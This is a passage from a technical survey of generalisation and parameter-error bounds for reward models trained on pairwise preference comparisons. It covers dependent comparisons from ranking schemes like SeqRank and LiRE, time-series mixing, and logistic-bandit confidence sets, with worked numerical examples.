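The policy that generates later trajectories has already trained on earlier labels, as with some of the InstructGPT comparisons, so a label from the first round can influence every later comparison. The graph omits this influence because the theorem uses the largest degree within a single round and neither lemma counts neighbours in other rounds.

A dependency graph that included the dependence created by adaptive queries would join each comparison to all later ones. Δ + 1 would then equal S, and the bound would not shrink as data accumulated. The theorem can at best cover rounds collected from a fixed policy, with fresh trajectories in each round. Other proofs allow for adaptive queries by conditioning on the past, but this one relies on independence between rounds.

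### Noiseless answers

Hwang and colleagues assume that the rater always prefers the trajectory with the higher true reward, so the answers never contradict each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model they fit, answers can contradict each other. For three trajectories with scores 1, 0.5 and 0, independent Bradley–Terry answers to all three pairs form a cycle 21 per cent of the time. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, describe as relatively strong even the weaker condition that the preference probabilities be consistent with one overall ranking.

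In the root scheme, one wrong answer can lead to several wrong labels. Suppose that in the example with ten trajectories, the rater wrongly prefers the one with reward 3 to the current best, which has reward 8. The method then infers that the trajectory with reward 3 also beats those with rewards 5, 6 and 4. The next challenger, with reward 7, beats the trajectory with reward 3, so the method infers that it also beats the one with reward 8, bringing the total to five wrong labels, including the rater's original error.

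Noiseless answers also conflict with the limit on the weights. If some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, scaling it up always lowers the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Hwang and colleagues use this property to argue that the training loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of reward updates. But their generalisation bound requires bounded weights, so the loss cannot approach zero.

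The argument about training speed has another weakness. It is based on one update per batch of pairs, so a method that produces twice as many pairs makes twice as many updates. But a developer with ordinary pairs could make just as many updates by going through the data twice.

### The experiments

Hwang and colleagues (2023) tested both schemes on simulated tasks, five in locomotion from DeepMind Control Suite and six in manipulation from Meta-World. They added each scheme to an existing method, Meta-Reward-Net, and compared the results with those of Meta-Reward-Net using ordinary pairs. All three versions received the same number of answers for a given task, between 200 and 40,000, and the team ran each version with ten random seeds. The answers in these tests followed the true reward.

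| Average result | Ordinary pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, reward per episode | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Manipulation, success rate | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Real robot, success rate | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| Real robot, reward-model accuracy | 75.8% | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| User satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 3.93 |

The root scheme improved average reward in locomotion by 29.0 per cent and average success rate in manipulation by 25.0 per cent. These figures compare averages across tasks, so tasks with large reward changes affect them most. Reward on one locomotion task, Quadruped Walk, rose from 353.5 to 728.8, which accounts for 63 per cent of the total gain.

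The root scheme led on all 11 tasks, but results varied widely between seeds. If the runs are independent, its lead is more than twice its standard error only on Quadruped Walk and Hopper Hop. The sequential scheme did worse than ordinary pairs on three of the six manipulation tasks, though not always by a clear margin. Hwang and colleagues suggest that generalisation error may be responsible, but the degree limits imply a tighter guarantee for the sequential scheme than for the root scheme, which did much better.

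Thirty-five people also supplied answers for a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. Thirty of them gave 20 answers each to fine-tune models that had already trained on simulated feedback. The other five gave 200 answers each to train models from scratch. In the models trained from scratch, the root scheme beat ordinary pairs by 47.7 per cent and the sequential scheme beat them by 38.6 per cent. Participants found it convenient to compare each new trajectory with their favourite so far. Hwang and colleagues report that the distance the cheetah covered was the most important criterion, so the trajectories were probably easier to rank consistently than, for example, texts judged on helpfulness.

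For the real-robot test, the team trained a UR-5 arm in simulation to place a block at a target. They then fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps in the real world with 800 answers per method. Reward-model accuracy is the measure closest to what a generalisation bound describes, but the paper does not give separate training and test figures, so the gap between them cannot be calculated.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dependence, because the root scheme also yields more pairs than ordinary comparison, uses fewer trajectories and concentrates on the best ones. Training on root-scheme answers with and without the inferred labels would separate the effect of those labels from that of the choice of questions. Training on the same number of independently labelled pairs could then show how much the dependence reduces accuracy.

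### The case for more labels, and later work

Hwang and colleagues argue that developers should prioritise the number of pairs per answer over worst-case generalisation error. They report that both schemes beat ordinary pairs on average, and that on Quadruped Walk both reached higher rewards with less variation as the number of answers rose from 100 to 4,000. From this they infer that, given enough answers, the extra labels affect performance more than the added dependence does.

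The results support the root scheme as a way to train these agents, but a loose upper bound gives little information about the size of the actual gap. Hwang and colleagues expect a tighter bound, because the root scheme had the most accurate reward model even though their theorem gives it no advantage over ordinary pairs.

No one appears to have proved a tighter bound for either scheme since. Later work has instead extracted more labels from each answer. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, which places each new trajectory in a ranked list by binary search. The rater compares it with the trajectory in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. LiRE yielded 11.3 pairs per answer, against 2.2 for the paper's version of the sequential scheme, which allows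 ties. With 500 answers on Meta-World tasks, agents succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time with LiRE and 61.8 per cent with the sequential scheme.

Choi and colleagues also varied the length of the lists while keeping the total at 500 answers. On a button-pressing task, success rose from 36.9 per cent with separate pairs to 77.7 per cent with a single long list, even though longer lists made the data more dependent. Longer lists also contained many more pairs, so this test does not isolate the effect of dependence either.

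A complete list's one theoretical advantage over SeqRank is that it includes every pair, so easy pairs are not overrepresented. With noiseless labels, the earlier argument for comparing every pair applies within each list. Choi and colleagues' default of 100 answers per list covers about 47 trajectories, or 23 disjoint pairs. With logistic loss and BΓ = 1, the bound would be about 0.34 for five such lists and 0.16 for 500 ordinary pairs.

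*ResponseRank* (2025), which learns from signals of preference strength, notes that SeqRank and LiRE both need control over which questions the rater sees. Developers therefore cannot apply either scheme to a dataset that someone else has collected. Extra labels have also caused difficulty in theory for longer rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh observed in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) that several earlier guarantees for ranking feedback do not improve as rankings get longer, and can get worse, although longer rankings carry more information.

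## Bounds for data ordered in time

The running example has 500 independent trajectories, but a laboratory may instead cut its segments from one long run. Suppose an agent with a fixed policy acts without interruption, and the laboratory divides the record into 10,000 consecutive segments of 50 steps. Raters compare the first segment with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which again gives 5,000 comparisons. Every segment may depend on all earlier ones, so a dependency graph would join every comparison to every other, and the 5,000 comparisons would count as one. Segments far apart may still be almost independent, and a bound can use this if the analyst knows how quickly the dependence fades.

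The raters are a fixed panel, and the laboratory assigns them to comparisons at random. If the panel were itself a sample, the methods below would fail, because a rater's tastes would make their judgements dependent, and that dependence would not weaken with time.

### Mixing and blocking

The mixing coefficient β(k) measures how much the past of a series reveals about its future after a gap of k. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, define it as

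β(k) = max over t of E[max over A of |P(A | comparisons up to t) − P(A)|],

where A can be any event that involves only comparisons from t + k onwards. A series is β-mixing if β(k) falls to zero as k grows.

A simple series with β(k) = e^(−k/10) repeats the previous comparison, including its label, with probability e^(−1/10) ≈ 0.905 and otherwise draws a fresh one, with no two fresh draws the same. The probability of no fresh draw in k comparisons is (e^(−1/10))^k = e^(−k/10).

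In 1994 Bin Yu developed a technique called blocking, which replaces such a series with independent blocks and slightly increases the probability that the bound fails. For n = 5,000, it works as follows.

1. Cut the series into 50 blocks of 100 comparisons and set aside the 25 even-numbered blocks. At least 100 comparisons now separate any two of the odd-numbered blocks.
2. Replace the last odd block with an imaginary one that has the same distribution but is independent of the others. By the definition of β, this changes the probability of any event by at most β(100), or 0.000045.
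3. Do the same for the other odd blocks until all 25 are independent. This takes 24 replacements, so the total change, called the coupling error, is at most 24 × 0.000045 = 0.0011.
4. Apply McDiarmid's inequality and the coin-toss swap to whole blocks. The average loss in a block lies between 0 and M, so each block counts as one example.
5. Repeat the argument for the even blocks. The training loss is the average of the losses on the two halves, so its largest gap is at most the average of theirs.

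Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh used blocking to prove a Rademacher bound. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, restates it for n = 2aμ, where a is the length of a block and μ is the number of blocks in each half. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ 2𝓡_μ + M√(ln(1/δ′)/(2μ)),  where δ′ = δ − 4(μ − 1)β(a).

The Rademacher complexity for μ examples, 𝓡_μ, is at most BΓ/√μ for the linear model. With BΓ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 25 blocks, the gap is at most 0.726, so the bound is vacuous.

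Changing the block length hardly helps. Shorter blocks are more numerous but increase the coupling error, which uses up the entire 5 per cent when blocks contain 78 comparisons or fewer. The best length, about 86 comparisons, gives a gap of 0.695. Getting the gap below 0.111, the width of the useful range, would take about 280,000 comparisons.

Blocking is wasteful in this example. When each comparison repeats the last with probability 0.905, the effective sample size for the variance of an average loss is about 250, ten times the number of blocks. There are fewer blocks because the alternating scheme halves the count and because the gap between blocks must grow with the logarithm of n to keep the coupling error small.

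Gahtan and Bronstein avoid the halving by keeping only one comparison from each block. With blocks of 100, this leaves 50 nearly independent comparisons and discards the other 4,950 labels. An analyst can keep all the labels by extending the earlier argument about rounds and splitting the series into 125 groups of 40. The first group contains comparisons 1, 126, 251 and so on, and the second contains 2, 127, 252 and so on. The coupling errors of all the groups total 0.018.

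| Treatment of the 5,000 comparisons | Number counted as independent | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As independent data | 5,000 | 0.051 |
| Alternating blocks of 100 | 25 | 0.726 |
| One comparison from each block of 100 | 50 | 0.512 |
| 125 interleaved groups | 40 | 0.589 |

### From steps to comparisons

The mixing coefficient of the comparisons differs from that of the agent's individual steps. Each comparison here covers 100 steps, so β(k) = e^(−k/10) means that dependence falls by a factor of e roughly every 1,000 steps.

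Overlapping windows need wider spacing. Gahtan and Bronstein point out that if each example is a window of q steps and a new window starts at every step, mixing begins only once the windows no longer overlap. In one of their cases, with about 18,000 windows of 32 steps, allowing for the overlap reduces the number of usable windows from about 390 to 230.

If segments are paired at random, a comparison may contain one segment from early in the run and one from late in it, and then no ordering of the comparisons keeps dependent ones close together. The laboratory can instead space out the segments before pairing them. It keeps 500 segments with 11,500 steps between one and the next, which makes them independent up to a coupling error of 0.005. It then treats them as the 500 trajectories of the running example and follows the original schedule of 20 rounds. The gap is at most 0.230, compared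 with 0.228 for independent trajectories. The agent has to run for 5.8 million steps instead of 500,000, but the number of labels is still 5,000. In a simulator, the extra steps may cost much less than extra labels.

Drawing segments from a replay buffer, as Hwang and colleagues do, can also change the dependence. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies this for deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the long-term reward of each action. It proves that a sample from the buffer mixes at least as fast as the original run if the sample has no duplicates and stays in time order. Uniform sampling with replacement, the usual practice, does not meet these conditions. Experiments in several standard test environments found that the stored data violated the independence assumption, although correlations within sampled batches fell roughly exponentially.

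### Online algorithms

Agarwal and Duchi (2012), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, instead analyse online algorithms, an approach that covers logistic regression directly. An online algorithm goes through the comparisons one at a time, incurring the loss of its current weight list on each comparison before updating the weights. Its regret is its total loss minus that of a fixed weight list on the same comparisons. Online-to-batch conversion turns a bound on regret into a bound on the excess risk of the average of the algorithm's weight lists.

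Agarwal and Duchi show that low regret, which is enough for a generalisation bound with independent data, is not enough with dependent data. Their example is a series of +1s and −1s in which each value usually repeats the last. An algorithm that predicts repetition does very well while it follows the series, but every fixed prediction has the same expected loss under the series' long-run distribution. Agarwal and Duchi therefore also require stability, meaning that the weights change little from one step to the next. The current weights are then almost the same as those the algorithm will use τ steps later, when the next comparison is nearly independent of the present.

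Their strongest results assume φ-mixing, which is stricter than β-mixing because the dependence must fade after every possible past, not just on average. Their definition is less demanding than usual in one respect, because only the distribution of a single later comparison has to approach the long-run distribution. The run therefore does not have to start from the long-run distribution.

For logistic loss and φ(k) that falls exponentially, the excess risk with d features is of order d(log n)²/n, when the other constants stay fixed. This is much faster than 1/√n, but it requires three further conditions:

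- Inputs and weights are bounded, so that the logistic loss stays curved over the whole range of scores.
- The covariance matrix of the inputs is positive definite, which means that the features vary in every direction.
- The laboratory uses a particular online algorithm, a variant of "follow the approximate leader" that sees the features of each comparison before it picks the weights.

An ordinary logistic fit therefore falls outside the theorem. The constants are also large. With ten features, 5,000 comparisons, φ(k) = e^(−k/10) and BΓ = 1, two terms of the bound add up to at least 10 for any τ, although the excess risk cannot exceed 1. Agarwal and Duchi's bound for general convex losses is of order log n/√n and does not depend on the number of features, but it is also uninformative here because it gives about 1.3 before adding the regret.

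The same paper also covers the case where a laboratory will use the model on the same run. The bound on the average excess loss over the next m comparisons has two extra terms, a small one for mixing and one that shrinks like τ/m.

### Dependence that fades along a graph

The interleaved groups above are sets of comparisons at least 125 places apart. In *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, Abélès, Clerico and Neu extend this idea from positions in time to distances in a graph. They define the fractional d-chromatic number by replacing the independent sets in the definition of χ_f with sets whose members are all at least d edges apart. This number equals χ_f when d = 2, and is about d for a long series where each example has an edge to the next.

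The proof uses a game with one round per comparison. In each round, a player picks a probability distribution over weight vectors and gains that distribution's risk minus its loss on the comparison. The fitted distribution's total gap between risk and loss equals the player's total gain plus the player's regret relative to the fitted distribution. With independent data, the player cannot predict the next comparison, so the total gain stays close to zero and the regret limits the gap. In a time series, recent comparisons would help the player predict the next one, so the player sees each comparison only after a delay. The graph version generalises this delay, and its guarantee depends on the mixing rate and the chromatic number.

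To apply this bound to comparisons, the analyst would need a graph in which dependence weakens with each edge. Shared trajectories do not produce that pattern, because two comparisons with no trajectory in common are independent in the running example. Increasing d beyond 2 would therefore only reduce the effective sample size. The bound would suit trajectories that branch from one another, as when a laboratory restarts an agent from saved points, if trajectories far apart in the tree are nearly independent. The analyst would also have to know the rate at which dependence decays, and every comparison would need the same distribution. As with the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee extends to the average weight list.

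### Lauer's unmodified bounds

Lauer claims that dependent data need no correction. According to his theorems, the standard Rademacher bounds hold in the same form for any sequence of examples, as do bounds based on the VC dimension, another measure of the richness of a set of models. For the 5,000 comparisons, his result would give 0.051, the same figure as for independent data, whatever the mixing rate.

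He bounds the expected loss on each example, averaged over the n examples and over every run that could have occurred. If the distribution does not change over time, this is the same risk R(θ) as in the other bounds. For his basic theorems, he assumes only that the loss is bounded.

These theorems cannot be right as stated, because the earlier example of one comparison recorded 5,000 times meets all the assumptions and its gap is always 0.5. The problem also arises without fitting. If every example copies a single draw, a fixed classifier with an error rate of one half makes no training errors half the time, which gives a gap of 0.5. For that one classifier, Lauer's bound would limit the gap to 0.077 with 95 per cent confidence.

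The proofs fail at the two steps that need independence. For the swap, Lauer pairs each example with an independent copy and notes that the difference between their losses is equally likely to be positive or negative. This holds for each difference alone, but multiplying the differences by separate coin tosses also requires that flipping the signs of only some of them leave their joint distribution unchanged. When all the training examples are copies of one example, their errors have the same sign, and the coin tosses cancel errors that do not cancel in the data.

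His version of McDiarmid's inequality has a similar flaw. He assumes that the limits obtained by replacing example i depend only on the examples before it. But the limits also depend on the original example i, because the later examples still carry information about it.

A version of the claim does hold for the conditional risk, which Lauer contrasts with his own. This risk averages the expected loss on each comparison given all the comparisons before it. For one θ fixed in advance, the difference between each loss and this expectation has mean zero given the past, however strong the dependence. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums of such differences, limits the gap between the conditional risk and the training loss to 0.023 for 5,000 comparisons, as with independent data. For the 5,000 copies, the first comparison determines all the rest, so the two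 quantities are almost equal. Lauer cites work by Rakhlin and colleagues and by Kuznetsov and Mohri that extends such bounds to whole sets of models using other measures of complexity.

The effective sample size stays at n for bounds on one-step-ahead predictions along the training run, but shrinks for bounds on performance on a fresh run. A reward model usually needs a guarantee for fresh runs.

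### Recent work on effective sample size

Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, prove a bound in which the analyst chooses the effective sample size, up to the full length of the series. A larger choice shrinks the model-complexity terms but increases a term that depends on β. They apply the theorem only to squared error, but its conditions also hold for logistic loss with bounded weights and inputs, because the loss then changes gradually with both. For the linear model, the complexity term grows with the square root of the number of features, unlike in the Rademacher bound. The constants appear only in the proofs, so a laboratory would have to work them out before it could compute the bound.

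*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives an explicit formula for data whose distribution switches between two states, such as calm and crisis in a financial market. If both states are equally common and g is the sum of the two switching probabilities, the effective sample size for the guarantee is at least ng/(ln(2n) + 2). For n = 5,000 and g = 0.095, this lower bound is about 42, close to the 40 from the interleaved groups. The paper is a preprint, and Poudel is still seeking feedback on it.

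Researchers disagree about whether dependence also changes the rate at which error falls. In Halgryn and colleagues' bounds for squared error, dependence makes the exponent worse. Bi and Calhoun (2025), who also study squared error, claim in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* that dependence reduces the effective sample size but leaves the exponent unchanged. They only sketch the proof, but learning curves from their simulated series have similar slopes at different levels of correlation. The two papers study different models, and a worse exponent in an upper bound may come from the proof rather than the data.

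Gahtan and Bronstein tested the effect of dependence by training forecasting networks on simulated and physiological series. When they held the number of observations constant, stronger dependence appeared to make the generalisation gap larger. When they held the effective sample size for the variance constant, stronger dependence could make the gap smaller. Part of the reason may be that the more dependent series then contain more data. At a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring observations, a series has to be nine times as long as an independent one to have the same effective sample size. In these experiments, the gap was roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size, so it shrank much faster than the square-root rate in worst-case bounds.

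#### Avoiding the loss for squared error

For squared error, some results avoid the reduction in sample size almost entirely. Ingvar Ziemann and Stephen Tu proved in 2022 that least squares on a time series can match the rate for independent data once the series is long enough. Their theorem assumes a correct model and noise with mean zero given the past. In 2024 Ziemann, Tu and two colleagues removed the assumption of a correct model and confined the direct effect of mixing to a term that shrinks faster than the main one. Both results exclude models whose errors are rare but very large.

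These theorems bound the excess risk, which may not be subject to the reduction even when the generalisation gap is. If a run happens to contain many easy comparisons, every model's training loss will be too low, which widens the gap but has less effect on which model fits best. When the noise has mean zero given the past, the errors that affect the choice of weights largely cancel, even if the inputs are strongly correlated.

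Neither theorem covers logistic loss. Agarwal and Duchi's fast rate does, but it still replaces n with roughly n/τ.

Part of the benefit carries over to the logistic gap if the labels are independent given what the raters saw. The earlier method of separating trajectories from labels then also works for a time series. The part of the gap due to label noise is still at most 0.026. Only the bound on the part due to the choice of segments has to rely on the 40 nearly independent comparisons in each interleaved group, and that part is at most 0.261. The whole gap is therefore at most 0.287, which is about half of the 0.589 in the table but still well above 0.111. The series that repeats whole comparisons does not meet the condition of independent labels, because it repeats the label noise too.

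### Unknown mixing rates

All the calculations with β or φ treat the mixing rate as known, which it rarely is. Lauer notes that β is difficult to estimate from the data. Its definition involves every possible event in the past and future of the series, and an analyst can't check them all with a finite dataset. The analyst has to assume some structure before estimating β, for instance that the next comparison depends only on the last few.

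Autocorrelation is much easier to measure, and Gahtan and Bronstein use it to match series in their experiments, but it can miss dependence. For example, if hard comparisons come in long stretches but which trajectory wins is unpredictable throughout, the losses are autocorrelated even though the labels are not.

Small errors in the mixing rate can invalidate the guarantee. If dependence fades by a factor of e every 20 comparisons instead of every 10, β(100) is 0.0067 and the correction 4(μ − 1)β(a) for 25 blocks rises from 0.004 to 0.65. This exceeds the 0.05 failure probability allowed at 95 per cent confidence, so the theorem gives no bound at that confidence for that block length.

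Slow changes are even harder to detect. Suppose the agent's environment has two equally common modes and switches between them with probability 1 in 10,000 at each comparison. Then β(100) is at least 0.49, but 61 per cent of 5,000-comparison runs contain no switch. An analyst with such a run would see only the fast mixing within one mode.

A laboratory that can restart its agent independently does not need to know the mixing rate. It could collect 100 independent runs of 50 comparisons each and treat each run as one example. As with the 100 rounds of SeqRank, the gap is then at most 0.361, whatever the dependence within a run. This bound is tighter than any direct bound in the table for a single run, even though those bounds assume a known mixing rate.

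## Bounds on the fitted parameters when labels are independent given the comparisons

A laboratory may also want to know how close its fitted weights are to the true ones. Comparisons that share trajectories need not weaken this kind of guarantee. Suppose all raters follow one Bradley–Terry model whose weights θ⋆ have length at most B, and each label depends only on the comparison shown. Then the sample size in the bound is the full 5,000 labels of the running example, although they involve only 500 trajectories. But the guarantee covers only the comparisons in the training set, and extending it to new trajectories makes it depend on the number of trajectories again.

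### Label errors with mean zero

If the training loss had zero slope at θ⋆, the fit would recover θ⋆ exactly, provided the inputs vary in every direction. The actual slope is

∇R̂(θ⋆) = −(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ,

where eᵢ is again the label minus its probability pᵢ. When pᵢ = 0.57, for example, eᵢ is 0.43 with probability 0.57 and −0.57 with probability 0.43, so its mean is zero.

Each label error has mean zero, whatever its comparison has in common with others. Shared trajectories therefore add nothing to the variance of the sum of these errors, and the errors tend to cancel just as they would if every comparison involved unrelated trajectories.

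### The bound of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues turn this property into a bound on the error Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆. They measure the error with the matrix V = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which describes how the training inputs vary:

‖Δ‖_V = √(ΔᵀVΔ) = √((1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵀxᵢ)²).

This is the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the training comparisons. Large errors in the weights add almost nothing to it if they lie along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary.

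The argument compares the slope of the training loss at θ⋆ and at θ̂, moving in the direction Δ. Let γ be the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over the allowed score differences. Between θ⋆ and θ̂ the slope rises by at least γ‖Δ‖²_V. At θ̂ it cannot be positive, because otherwise a small step back towards θ⋆ would lower the loss, and θ̂ already minimises it. The slope at θ⋆ must therefore be at most −γ‖Δ‖²_V, which means that

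γ‖Δ‖²_V ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢΔᵀxᵢ ≤ ‖(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ‖_{V⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_V.

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by γ‖Δ‖_V leaves a bound that depends only on the noise. (Zhu and colleagues reach the same inequality by comparing losses instead of slopes, though their expansion omits a factor of one half.)

With the inputs held fixed, the cross terms in the squared noise vanish on average, and its expected value is at most d/(4n) for d features. A tail bound for such quadratic forms, which Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

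‖Δ‖_V ≤ (1/(2γ)) √((d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

Zhu and colleagues state the result with an unspecified constant C, and add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to V in case the inputs do not vary in every direction:

‖Δ‖_{V+λI} ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

For the running example with ten features, the version with explicit constants gives ‖Δ‖_V ≤ 0.187 at 95 per cent confidence. The logistic loss has curvature at most 1/4, so the excess expected loss on the same pairs is at most ‖Δ‖²_V/8. If raters judged the same 5,000 pairs afresh, the fitted model's expected loss would therefore be within 0.0044 of the lowest possible.

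Unlike the Rademacher bound, this one depends on the number of features. With 100 features it rises to 0.43. With 4,000 it is 2.3, which is useless because the values that two models in the class give for the same score difference can never be more than 2 apart.

Labels from a ranked list are dependent even when the responses are fixed, so the argument has to treat each list as a unit. When the theorem is applied to rankings split into pairs, n is the number of lists. Zhu and colleagues also show that, with enough data, fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings is more precise than fitting to the pairs.

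### The curvature constant

At a score difference of z, the curvature of the logistic loss is

1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)),

which is also p(1 − p), the variance of the label if the model is right. It falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.197 at z = 1 and 0.0066 at z = 5. A score difference of 5 already means that one trajectory wins 99.3 per cent of the time. Raising the difference further hardly changes the labels, so they reveal little about its exact size.

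γ is the value at z = BΓ, the largest score difference the class allows. Increasing BΓ from 1 to 5 raises the bound for ten features from 0.187 to 5.5, and it would take about 875 times as many comparisons to bring it back down.

Zhu and colleagues' lemma uses too large a value for γ. This value comes from the largest score of a single trajectory, but the difference between two scores can be twice as large, which their proof takes into account. At BΓ = 5, the lemma would give γ = 0.070 instead of 0.0066.

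### Questions chosen from earlier answers

Holding all the inputs fixed works only if the schedule does not depend on the labels, so it fails for SeqRank's root scheme. A weaker property still holds: each label error has mean zero given the current pair and all earlier comparisons and answers. The running sum of these errors is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its history, is its current value.

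Research on logistic bandits relies on this property. In a logistic bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and observes a yes-or-no outcome whose probability follows a logistic model. Its choices depend on earlier outcomes, so the bounds have to hold under that dependence. They are self-normalised, meaning they measure the noise Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ against a matrix built from the same inputs. The more often the algorithm chooses options that lie along one direction, the more noise the bound allows in that direction.

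A standard form comes from a 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. Let W = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with λ chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n at once,

‖Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ‖²_{W⁻¹} ≤ ½ ln(det(W)^{1/2} / (λ^{d/2} δ)).

With ten features and λ = 10, the resulting bound on ‖Δ‖_V is 0.26, compared with 0.187 for a fixed schedule. The larger bound holds even if the laboratory chooses each question based on earlier answers and stops whenever it likes.

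This form still divides by γ, so it loosens quickly as BΓ grows. In 2020, Faury and colleagues reduced the problem by using each label's actual variance instead of the worst case, and Abeille and colleagues refined the result in 2021. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) restates both results with explicit constants. Under the 2021 version, with ten features and 5,000 comparisons, the total training loss at θ⋆, including a penalty on the weights, exceeds its minimum by at most 130 when BΓ = 1 and at most 946 when BΓ = 5.

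*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) uses the set of Faury and colleagues because it simplifies the analysis, but notes that tighter ones exist. A short argument with likelihood ratios leads to one of them. For any fixed θ, the probability that θ gives to all the labels so far, divided by the probability that θ⋆ gives to them, is a martingale with mean 1. The same is true of the average of this ratio over all weight lists of length at most B. By Ville's inequality, the average exceeds 1/δ at some point with probability at most δ. Weight lists close to θ̂ fit almost as well as θ̂ itself and make up a known share of the average. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n at once,

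n[R̂(θ⋆) − R̂(θ̂)] ≤ ln(1/δ) + d ln(2eBΓn/d),

provided 2BΓn is at least d. The right-hand side is 82 for BΓ = 1 and 98 for BΓ = 5. Converting it into a bound on ‖Δ‖_V still involves γ, but only through its square root.

| Bound on ‖Δ‖_V, ten features, 5,000 comparisons | BΓ = 1 | BΓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.19 | 5.5 |
| Adaptive questions, 2011 form with λ = 10 | 0.26 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive questions, likelihood ratio | 0.41 | 2.4 |
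| Largest possible error | 2 | 10 |

The 2011 form is therefore the better choice for adaptive questions when BΓ is small, and the likelihood-ratio form is better when it is large. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) covers the wider family of models that includes logistic regression. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives a bound for logistic regression with adaptive questions and very many features. This bound scales with the true or estimated variances of the labels. It holds from the start, whereas some earlier bounds hold only after the algorithm has explored every direction.

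An initial round of exploration can also reduce the effect of low curvature. The curvature of the logistic loss changes by at most a factor of e when the score difference changes by 1. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025), which studies outcomes with more than two categories, first collects enough data to confine the true parameters to a set whose members differ by at most 1 on every available option. After that, the analysis no longer needs a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the weights.

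Choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number of labels a laboratory needs. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the earlier questions covered least. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a related rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Their 84-parameter reward model, trained on 100 comparisons with labels from the true reward, was 73.4 per cent accurate. Another round of 50 trajectories raised accuracy to 77.4 per cent when they sampled at random and to 96.4 per cent when they chose trajectories to make the least-covered direction as well covered as possible.

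### From training comparisons to new trajectories

A small ‖Δ‖_V guarantees accurate scores only for comparisons like those in the training set. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions, whose true scores are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between the first two actions and one is between the second and third. The rater picks the worse action in that single comparison with probability 0.27, and when this happens the fitted weights usually favour the first or second action over the best one. More comparisons of the first two actions don't help, because they give no information about the weight of the feature that the two have in common. An error in that weight barely affects ‖Δ‖_V, since only one comparison in n involves the feature.

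Their remedy, pessimism, scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the confidence set, which penalises actions whose scores are uncertain given the data. The guarantee depends on how well the training comparisons cover the actions the best policy takes.

The requirement is weaker for new comparisons from the same source as the old ones. Let V⋆ = E[xxᵀ] be the population counterpart of V. If the model is correct, the excess risk on a new comparison is at most ‖Δ‖²_{V⋆}/8, so V needs to be at least some fraction of V⋆ in every direction. V is an average over pairs of trajectories, so it varies with the sample of trajectories, and repeated labels on the same trajectories do little to reduce that variation.

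The argument about rounds also works for matrices. Each round of the running example has 250 independent feature differences x, and Joel Tropp's 2012 matrix Chernoff bound limits the probability that the average of xxᵀ over them falls far below V⋆. The average over all 20 rounds satisfies the same bound. The bound depends on the largest possible leverage, xᵀV⋆⁻¹x, which is high if an input can point in a direction where inputs rarely vary. The average leverage is always d, so the largest is d at best.

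With ten features and a largest leverage of 10, V is at least 0.39 times V⋆ in every direction with probability 97.5 per cent. At the same confidence, the excess risk on the training pairs is at most 0.0048, so with 95 per cent confidence the excess risk on new trajectories is at most 0.0048/0.39 = 0.012. If the 5,000 comparisons had all involved different trajectories, this bound would be 0.0056. Reusing each trajectory 20 times therefore roughly doubles the bound, whereas it raised the Rademacher bound on the gap from 0.051 to 0.228.

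This is because the number of trajectories affects only the fraction that is 0.39 here, which approaches 1 as the laboratory adds trajectories. With too few trajectories, however, the argument gives no bound. It needs more than 120 trajectories for ten features, and 500 trajectories are enough for at most 34.

Whether an excess risk of 0.012 is small depends on how predictable the preferences are. If all feature differences have length 1 and point equally often in every direction, even the true weights, which have length 1, improve on guessing by only 0.012. If only one feature affects raters' choices and it always differs by 0.71, the true weights improve on guessing by 0.059.

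The bound also applies only to the gap between the risk and the lowest achievable risk. To estimate the risk itself, the laboratory still has to average losses over its 500 trajectories.

### When the logistic model is wrong

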